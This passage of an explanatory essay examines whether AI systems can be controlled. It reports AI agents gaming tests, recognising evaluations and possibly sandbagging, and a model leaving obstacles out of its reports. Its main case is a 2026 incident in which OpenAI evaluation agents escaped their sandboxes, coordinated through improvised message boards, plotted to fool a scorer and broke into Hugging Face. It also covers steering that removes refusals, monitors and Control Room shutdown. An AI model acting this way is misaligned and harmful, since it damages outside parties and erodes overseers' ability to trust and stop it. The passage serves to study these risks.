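The agents can only work on failures that someone has thought to measure, and nobody had thought to measure emergent misalignment until someone asked a code-writing model about boredom. Repairing one failure can also worsen another, so Sonnet 5 had to address all ten at once. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last if a model is then trained at length on other tasks, as commercial models usually are.

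### Changing activations

Developers can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by altering its activations while it runs. This is called *activation steering*.

Suppose one layer of a network computes just three numbers. On prompts that look like tests, their averages are (4, 3, 2), and on ordinary prompts they are (1, 2, 2). The difference, (3, 1, 0), is a direction that roughly stands for "this looks like a test". If a new prompt produces (5, 4, 7), an engineer can subtract the direction and pass (2, 3, 7) to the next layer, which then works as if the prompt looked less like a test. In general, the engineer replaces the activations h with

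h + αv,

where v is the direction and α sets how strongly to add it, or to subtract it if α is negative. The weights stay the same, and setting α to zero restores the original behaviour. A real layer has thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is no harder.

Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction for refusal in 13 open chat models. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones. This is quite close to what believers in programmability hope for, since one list of numbers controls one trait. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study used the same discovery to make a model more resistant to manipulation. But anyone with the weights, not just the developer, can strengthen or weaken the trait.

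Anthropic tested its commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model pointed out that it was being tested, or refused to answer for that reason, about 13% of the time. It also behaved unusually well when it recognised a test. The researchers found activation patterns in the network that they interpreted as concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", and these patterns had grown stronger during training. When the researchers steered the model by suppressing them, it mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. Even then, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

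Like retraining, steering can have side effects. A pattern that researchers label "suspicious content" may also help the model recognise real fraud, so suppressing it could cause misbehaviour unrelated to tests. Researchers know what a direction in a large model represents only as far as experiments have checked it, whereas the fruit network's two weights had exact meanings.

### From 0.8% to 62.8%

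In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

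All of these are large learned systems, so being learned doesn't by itself determine how often a system cheats. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. It would be odd for two companies' models to cluster like this if developers couldn't influence cheating. Gray Swan's explanation is that models often learn reward hacking in training, and both companies had strong reasons to work on the problem after July.

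But Gray Swan compared finished products, which differ in data, size, training methods and safeguards, so its figures can't show which of these matters, or whether a company reduced cheating on purpose or as a by-product of something else. Anthropic's experiment with the wording of training prompts is much better evidence about causes, because the researchers varied the wording and observed the effect on one kind of model.

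A low rate on one test also doesn't mean that a developer has its models under control in general. Gray Swan separately measured *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks succeeded least often against two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), although a Google model ranked last on the other test. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time.

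Even a 0.8% cheating rate isn't negligible. Gray Swan points out that agents get opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. At that rate, a company's agents would cheat about eight times a day if they had 1,000 such opportunities daily.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The rate at which agents cheat in a test applies outside it only if they behave the same way in both settings. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that test results alone can't establish that a model does so if it can tell when it is being tested.

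In an example from the paper, an agent has to cross a grid that contains deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have blue guardrails around a bridge, but in real use only half do. One agent always avoids the lava. A second avoids it when it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. A third tries to avoid the lava but relies on the guardrails to find its way, and makes mistakes without them. A tester who sees only the 1,000 layouts may be unable to tell the agents apart.

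The probability of a test record is the probability of the tester's inputs multiplied by the probability of each of the model's responses to them. If two models give every response with the same probability during the test, each possible record is as likely with one model as with the other. No analysis of the records can then tell the models apart, however many times the tester repeats the test.

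The theorem assumes that two such models exist, so it doesn't establish how likely a given model is to behave well only in tests. It also applies to models that don't recognise tests. For example, the fruit network trained only on baskets with as many pears as apples, so no number of those baskets will reveal its fault, but one basket with two apples and no pears will. A model that recognises tests may behave well on the new basket too, because it can treat that basket as part of a test.

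Such models are easy to make. Santos-Grueiro trained a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when there were explicit signs of a test and to behave differently when the same intent was only implicit. Betley and colleagues had earlier trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain marker was present. About half its answers to the eight questions were misaligned with the marker, but almost none were without it, so someone who didn't know about the marker would have found the model harmless.

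Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the largest possible difference in the probability of any action between tests and real use. I is the *mutual information* between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which is 0 if its observations reveal nothing about this and about 0.69 if they settle it. Suppose a model's only clue lets it guess correctly 55% of the time. Then I is about 0.005, and V is at most 0.1. If the model never misbehaves in tests, it misbehaves in at most 10% of real cases. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit rises to 86%. Developers can therefore learn more from tests that are harder to distinguish from real work, but an agent that works for hours sees many clues about whether it is being tested.

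The newest models seem to be getting better at noticing when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

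This model also had the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios. It may well cheat less than other models, but a model that recognised most of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in them could also have scored 0.8%. The better a model is at recognising tests, the weaker a good score is as evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The problem also affects tests of a model's abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests, while one outside group found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model detected it was being evaluated and underperformed, deliberately or not. Noisy tests or a real loss of skill could also explain the lower scores.

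Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only evidence from behaviour, so it does not apply to evidence that researchers get by looking inside the model. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. One such method is to suppress the activations associated with tests, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, but this works only on patterns that researchers have found.

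## Observations of emergent behaviour in models and groups of agents

Researchers can also learn from what systems do in real use or in very large runs. Programs trading on a stock market, for example, have no test to recognise. But nobody varies one factor at a time there, so people can argue for years about what caused an incident. They have argued this way about the American stock market crash of 6 May 2010, which involved trading programs that followed rules written by people.

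### The crash of 6 May 2010

The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already falling, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

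Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute. The program then sells about 900 in the next minute. If other firms pass contracts back and forth so quickly that the volume reaches 30,000, the program sells about 2,700, even though no additional buyers want to own them.

High-frequency traders, whose programs often hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the contracts at first. By 2:41 they held about 3,300 and began to sell too. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their holdings grew by only about 200. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes.

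At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard was designed to act when the next orders would move the price too far at once. During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and buyers returned. The price steadied when trading resumed and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

The pause did not cover individual shares, which many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving so fast. With few real offers left, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00.

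The exchange's owner, CME Group, objected that the fund's orders were legitimate and that more than half of its selling took place while prices were rising again. In 2015 American prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, the following year. But *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), by Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin, argues that Sarao's orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the fund's sale was enough to cause it, given the state of the market.

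The crash was weakly emergent, but no firm could have simulated it in advance, because no firm had the others' programs. The five-second pause worked anyway, because its trigger depended on the price and not on the cause of the fall, which is still disputed.

Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares as well. These rules halted trading 1,278 times on 24 August 2015, and traders struggled to price funds that held halted shares. People could rewrite the rules after the crash, but they did not foresee everything the new rules would do.

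### Abilities that appear with size

In AI research, "emergent" usually refers to single models. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score jumped.

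Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates the jump. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. If p rises steadily across four models of increasing size, from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their scores are 0.03%, 1%, 8% and 33%, which looks like a sudden gain in ability.

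When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with credit for partly correct answers, the sudden jump in performance at larger model sizes became a smooth rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. They also chose measures harsh enough to make image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

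This explains many of the jumps, but all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. For example, a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at the level of guessing until a model's general prediction error falls below a threshold, even with measures that give partial credit. Fitting a smooth curve after the larger model has been trained also doesn't show that its performance could have been predicted beforehand.

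Forecasts of AI performance have a mixed record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published attempts to predict performance on particular tasks from smaller models. Only 39% of the tasks improved in the regular way that such predictions need. Forecasts based on human judgement have not been much better. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, skilled general forecasters gave an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

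Broad averages are easier to extrapolate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026 its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was closer to four months. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the length by about 11 and the second by 64. A forecaster using the older rate would have correctly predicted that the tasks would get longer, but would have underestimated their length after two years by a factor of about six.

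An average of this kind also doesn't predict what a model will do during a long task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running work failed during limited internal use in new ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and then restored limited access. All these forecasts are about models working alone. A few days before OpenAI published that account, a large group of its agents had done something that no test of a single agent would have measured.

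### The break-in of July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. It told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Each was supposed to work without access to the internet or the other agents. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the models' full ability.

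The fullest account of what the agents did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Some of the agents' tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give access to the flag. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas in an internal service that supplied software to all the agents. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files.

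The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how they got the flag. OpenAI was not running that check, but the agents spent the next several days researching how to fool it.

In this research, the agents developed roles that nobody had assigned them. One agent with a large budget for its task gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited agents that were running out of budget and persuaded them to end their own runs early, giving up any chance of a good score, so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. METR's investigators think the group reached some results that no single agent of similar ability could have reached. But the agents also made confident predictions that were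 wrong, got into conflicts, and did not find a general way past the scorer during the period METR examined.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. On 11 July agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's systems, and most of the agents on the message board switched to the new project. About 700 took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out, but METR found that such concerns very rarely made a difference.

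METR's investigators had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By that classification, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents more simply as looking for solutions to steal. By either account, the agents wanted a better score and had no interest in harming Hugging Face.

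The evidence for METR's version is more detailed but has weaknesses. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. The records were far too long for people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. They found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, critics objected that OpenAI chose the dates and questions, could remove confidential material, and did not let the investigators run the model responsible for the other 95%.

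Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR's investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Detection by OpenAI played no part in ending the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and, as Kang and Kim report, attributed the whole operation to an autonomous agent system. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

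### A security failure or a failure of training

Those who see an ordinary security failure can point to the warnings in OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got onto the internet during training, with help from an earlier message board | A team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access at around this time |
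| 27 June | Searched the research network for ways in | Traced an alert to the agents and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the software service, which they had taken over | Took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Had restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
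| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | Responded to an alert, stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face |

On this reading, OpenAI gave powerful hacking agents a shared service with security holes and did not act firmly enough on several warnings. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Better security would have stopped the attack even if nobody understood the agents any better. LeCun's remark about leaky sandboxes fits this reading.

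However, OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Kang and Kim's theorem implies that finding no flaws does not prove there are none.

The other reading is based on what the agents had learned in training. OpenAI searched the records of the main model's training runs and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles in forbidden ways. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but the page offered no way to do it. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. Such probing became more common as training went on.

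OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool. It believes that this training generalised to agents that were supposed to be working alone, and led to the unofficial message boards. As with emergent misalignment, training for one behaviour also produced an unintended one.

ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. So the people who wrote the test, those who trained the model for persistence and those who set the budgets all contributed to the attack on another company, though none of them specified it.

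OpenAI later found that the standing instructions and surrounding software of its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during this test. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, but they are encouraging for people who want to control models with written instructions. The reduction might still not be enough with so many agents, because a hundredth of 700 is seven, and one agent found the method that hundreds of others then used to get data out of Hugging Face.

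Either repair alone would have prevented this break-in. In a sealed network, the agents would still have plotted against the scorer but would not have reached anyone else, and agents that kept to their instructions would not have exploited the network's vulnerabilities. The incident therefore doesn't show which repair matters more in general. A sealed network works even on agents whose training went wrong in ways nobody has discovered, but it is only an option in a laboratory, since useful agents have to act outside the laboratory.

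### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

After OpenAI decided to stop, the shutdown took several days. Responders ended the test on 20 July, reported the main model's family shut down by 23 July, and found another version still running on 29 July. In September a different agent got online from a training sandbox. It ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*.

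In November OpenAI described a system designed to do this much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, an argument with evidence that the job is safe to run. The job gets an identification number, which it sends with each request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised. To stop the job, someone marks the number as terminated, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

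Because there are a huge number of requests, the software reuses a recent permission for a short time instead of asking again for every request. This causes the delay, since a job can continue until its last permission expires. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. It put the check in the software that runs the models because researchers constantly write and change their own code, and a safeguard there would be easy to lose.

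If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, all requests are refused. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that this rule at first covered only research on the most advanced models and was due to cover the rest within days. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system.

Like the five-second pause in 2010, this kind of control does not require anyone to predict or understand what it stops. An agent needs the model's next output to continue, whatever its motive or plan. Control Room is also ordinary code, which people can read, test and perhaps verify. It is the best example so far of the argument that programmers can control a learned system through the software around it.

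But the 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to the attack came six days after the attack had ended, and a faster switch would not have shortened that delay. The decision can be made by people or by a monitor, a second AI model that watches the first. According to The Insider, such a monitor caught the September incident. In August, OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Detection therefore still depends partly on a learned system. METR's monitor sympathised with the agents it read about, and a monitor that does so might raise the alarm late.

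Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as stealing data or leaving software on another company's computers. OpenAI therefore tries to prevent such actions. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

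### How often such things happen

The July incident proves that a large group of agents can organise itself and attack a company without anyone telling it to. It gives very little idea of how often this would happen. The 700 attackers read the same messages and nearly all ran on the same model, so they are closer to one case than to 700 independent ones.

If a company ran 100 comparable tests and exactly one ended in a break-in, the estimated break-in rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about one in 4,000 to one in 18. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many comparable tests there actually were, or has an agreed way to decide which ones count.

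OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been rare, but several of the conditions behind it were common. Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, impossible tasks made up a fifth or more of the test, and OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to be persistent. METR was not allowed to investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have also escaped from sandboxes to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies. These incidents show that the problem isn't confined to one company, but not how often it occurs, because the list leaves out the runs in which nothing happened.

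It also leaves out anything nobody noticed. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity in OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server.

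## Measurements on analog, optical and living hardware

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on ordinary digital chips, as the leading AI models do. Engineers have also built neural networks from analog circuits, light and living cells, the kinds of machine that Dyson expects to escape programmers' control. These networks are tiny compared with a frontier model with a trillion parameters. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that chips with programmable arrays of resistors hold fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the largest programmable optical devices have about 10 million pixels. Experiments on such hardware can show how well people can direct, inspect and repair it. Nobody has built a large non-digital AI, so these experiments can't show how one would behave.

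### Analog chips that differ from one another

Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner and colleagues (2026) studied an analog circuit that works much like the resistors in the fruit bill. Each neuron receives several currents, which add up where the wires meet. Transistors block the total if it is negative, which gives the ReLU function, and other transistors scale the result by a weight. The currents are continuous, but a six-bit register stores each weight as one of 64 values between −2 and 2. Engineers train the network on a digital computer and then write the weights into the registers.

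They can therefore read, copy and replace the stored weights exactly. But no two chips are physically identical. A slightly thicker layer of oxide changes how well a transistor conducts, so a stored weight of 1 might act like 0.9 on one chip and 1.1 on another.

Designers usually check the effect by simulating a large number of randomly varied circuits. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues wanted to cover a whole range of chips at once, as verifiers of digital networks cover a range of inputs. More than 50 physical parameters affect the circuit, but two of them, φ₁ and φ₂, account for most of the variation. Both equal 1 on an ideal chip. For each of the 64 stored values, the researchers fitted a formula for the weight w that the circuit actually applies:

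w = Σ aₗₘ φ₁ˡ φ₂ᵐ + φ₃, with l + m ≤ 3.

The coefficients aₗₘ come from simulations of a single neuron, and φ₃ is a small allowance for all the other parameters. A program then carries the full range of φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ through the network, layer by layer, and calculates bounds on the outputs.

The method keeps φ₁ and φ₂ in the formulas for the same reason that the better method for the heater network kept track of x. Suppose a chip compares the prices of a pear and an apple, and manufacturing multiplies both weights by the same factor φ, between 0.7 and 1.3. The pear weight, 3φ, is then between 2.1 and 3.9, and the apple weight, 2φ, between 1.4 and 2.6. Taken separately, these ranges allow an apple to cost more than a pear. But the difference is 3φ − 2φ = φ, which is at least 0.7, so pears cost more on every chip.

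The table gives the results for four small networks. Verified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a chip provably gets right whenever each of its main parameters is within one, two or three standard deviations (σ) of its ideal value.

| Task | Time for 1,000 simulations | Time for the proof | Accuracy of the ideal network | Verified at 1σ | Verified at 2σ | Verified at 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
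| Breast cancer diagnosis | 1.5 hours | 9.5 seconds | 98% | 96% | 95% | 27% |
| Iris species | 14 minutes | 1.2 seconds | 92% | 88% | 83% | 48% |
| Handwritten digits | 8.2 hours | 1.8 seconds | 87% | 78% | 71% | 59% |
| Handwritten digits (convolutional network) | 23 hours | 3.4 seconds | 93% | 81% | 64% | 28% |

Fitting the formulas took another 12 minutes, but engineers only have to do that once for each circuit design.

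A verified accuracy of 27% means that the method found no proof for the other 73% of inputs, either because some chip in the range gives the wrong answer or because the bounds are too loose. The chips may therefore get fewer than 73% of diagnoses wrong. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues conclude from the 2σ results that about 95% of chips would be usable. That seems slightly too high, because both parameters have to be within 2σ, which is true of about 91% of chips if the parameters vary independently. A manufacturer could presumably measure both parameters on each chip and discard those outside the range.

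On average, the bounds enclosed between 97.8% and 99.5% of the outputs, depending on the network, so even the 3σ results are not a guarantee for every chip. All the circuits were simulated, and the model leaves out noise and differences between transistors on the same chip.

The breast cancer network has only 384 weights, and the simpler digit network has 2,060. Abu-Haeyeh and colleagues point out that verification software can handle far larger networks. But the effects of manufacturing variation grow from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to be useful. Verification methods for digital networks therefore also work on analog ones, but verifying a deep analog network would require much more uniform chips.

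In *Physical neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control*, Vidamour, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) made each connection from electronic filters that pass certain frequencies. They trained the networks in simulation, chose the nearest settings the hardware could reach, and tested about 35,000 connections. One task was to predict a robot arm's position from the angles of its six joints. The largest networks did very well in simulation, but with the measured connections their errors were about twice those of ordinary digital networks. On the reverse task, finding joint angles that bring the arm to a given position, the hardware kept its advantage over digital networks of similar size.

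Engineers can reprogram these filters' settings and try again if a network performs badly, but they can't assume that the hardware will do exactly what the simulation did.

### Models built into hardware

Wright and colleagues propose giving up most of this programmability. Because people use foundation models (large general-purpose models) for many tasks without retraining them, manufacturers could build a trained model permanently into a device and release a new device about once a year. A rewritable memory cell needs extra circuitry and can be more than ten times as large as a read-only cell. Read-only cells would therefore hold more parameters in the same space, and the shorter distances between them would save time and energy.

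Their main example is a glass tube a metre long and a millimetre wide. Its refractive index, which determines how light travels through the glass, would vary between a trillion regions, each about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These variations would be the model's parameters. A laser pulse carrying the input would enter at one end, and detectors at the other end would read the answer from the light that came out. Wright and colleagues estimate that each pass would use about 100 microjoules, a ten-thousandth of what a digital chip would need. This is a rough calculation for a device nobody has built, and they warn that their estimates for the surrounding electronics may be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

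The nearest product on the market is a digital chip, the HC1, which the start-up Taalas announced in February 2026. The language model Llama 3.1 8B is built into its transistors. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), a single transistor stores four bits and does the related multiplication. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, reports that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best alternative, and uses a tenth of the power.

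Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters. Taalas planned to fit 20 billion on each of its next-generation chips, so a trillion-parameter model would need about 50 chips. The chipmaker AMD (2026) agreed in August to buy Taalas and plans to combine the technology with its own programmable processors. It completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional, according to the Korean news report *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026).

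### Weights that nobody can rewrite

An AI that took over the servers it runs on might be able to retrain itself or replace its own weights. Neither the AI nor an attacker could do this if the weights were built into the transistors or the glass. Wright and colleagues expect fixed models to be easier to regulate for this reason. A device could record surprising events, but it would not learn from them during its lifetime. People could review those records before training the next model, and test that model before manufacturing it.

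However, a model with fixed weights can still behave in different ways. The model in Franco and Gershenson's relay never changes, but its behaviour depends on its input, and no procedure can list all the safe inputs. The agents in July coordinated by posting messages, which models with hard-wired weights could also do.

Wright and colleagues also suggest that physics might limit such devices, as thermodynamics limits the efficiency of engines. Such a law might limit a device's speed or energy efficiency, but it is much harder to see how it could rule out harmful advice, since the same physical process can produce good or bad answers.

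The makers can't rewrite the weights either. A developer who discovers that an ordinary model gives dangerous medical advice can retrain it and replace the file on every server. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a fixed device might be hard to correct without physically changing it. They also expect damage from heat or cosmic rays to make each device behave a little differently over time, so owners would have to test their devices regularly.

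Taalas can make a chip for a new model by changing two of its metal layers, and The Next Platform reports that it takes two months to get from a set of weights to working circuit boards. Owners would then have to replace the old boards. Until then, they could use the chip's rewritable memory, which can hold *adapters*, small tables of numbers that adjust the model's behaviour. If W is a fixed table of weights and x is the input to it, the layer computes

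Wx + B(Ax),

where A and B are much smaller tables that people can change. For example, if W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, they contain 131,072 numbers between them, less than 1% as many. By changing these, an owner can correct some faults without touching W.

If an owner can use the adapters to correct the model, anyone else who can write to that memory can use them to corrupt it, possibly including the model itself if it were running as an agent with access to the machine. This follows from the design, though neither Taalas's announcement nor Wright and colleagues' discussion of control mentions it. Even a small change can matter a great deal, since Arditi and colleagues removed a model's refusals by removing one direction from its activations. A buyer who wants a model nobody can tamper with would have to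 lock the adapter memory too, and would then lose the quickest way to repair the model.

The finished chip also differs slightly from the model its developer tested. Taalas compressed Llama's weights to three or six bits each, and Bajic admits that this made its answers worse. Safety tests of the original model therefore probably don't fully cover the chip, and someone should repeat them on the chip.

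Whoever has the device can easily stop a fixed model by cutting the power, but a remote developer may not be able to. OpenAI's Control Room can halt a job because the software that runs the model repeatedly checks for permission, but a robot with a complete model inside it doesn't need to contact anyone. Manufacturers could build in a similar check, though the robot would then stop working whenever it lost its connection.

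### Mortal computation

A digital model can outlast any computer it runs on because its weights will work on another one. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described an alternative in which a network learns directly in cheap analog hardware whose exact properties are unknown. Its weights would suit the quirks of that particular device and be of little use in any other. Hinton called this *mortal computation* because what the network had learned would be lost when the device broke. Wright and colleagues quote him as saying that it "may be the only option" for running a trillion-parameter network on a few watts.

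Suppose two analog chips compute fruit bills. Chip A applies its apple setting 10% too high and its pear setting 10% too low. Training on chip A therefore produces settings of 1.82 for apples and 3.33 for pears, which give the correct prices of 2 and 3 coins on that chip. Chip B has the opposite errors, so if someone copies the settings to it exactly, apples cost 1.64 coins and pears cost 3.67.

Chip B can still learn from chip A by training on its answers, a method called *distillation*. But what chip B learns depends on the examples. If chip A only prices baskets with equal numbers of apples and pears, chip B may learn the wrong prices, as the digital network did.

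Copying matters for control because developers test one copy of a model and release others. They also keep old versions to return to, and researchers learn what training does by training several copies differently. These practices become less reliable if every device is different. But an AI tied to its own device couldn't escape by copying itself to another computer. Wright and colleagues note that such devices also couldn't pool what they learn as easily as digital models can. In 2023 Hinton gave digital models' ability to share knowledge as a reason to fear them more than analog AI.

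Wright and colleagues' fixed devices would be only partly mortal, because the manufacturer would keep the design and could make more of them. Each device would vary a little, so Wright and colleagues suggest correcting the differences with small digital networks before or after the analog part. Engineers might have to train these networks separately for every device.

In *reservoir computing*, researchers feed signals into a material with complicated natural behaviour and train only a simple program to interpret the response, not the material itself. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of unconventional neural hardware, mentions reservoirs made from a bucket of water and from the body of a soft robot. People can copy and edit the program that interprets the ripples in the bucket, but a copy will work properly only with a bucket that ripples in much the same way.

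### Neurons that play Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that neurons in a dish had learned to play a simplified version of the video game Pong. The team grew roughly 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses signaled the ball's position, and the cells' activity in two areas of the grid moved the paddle up or down.

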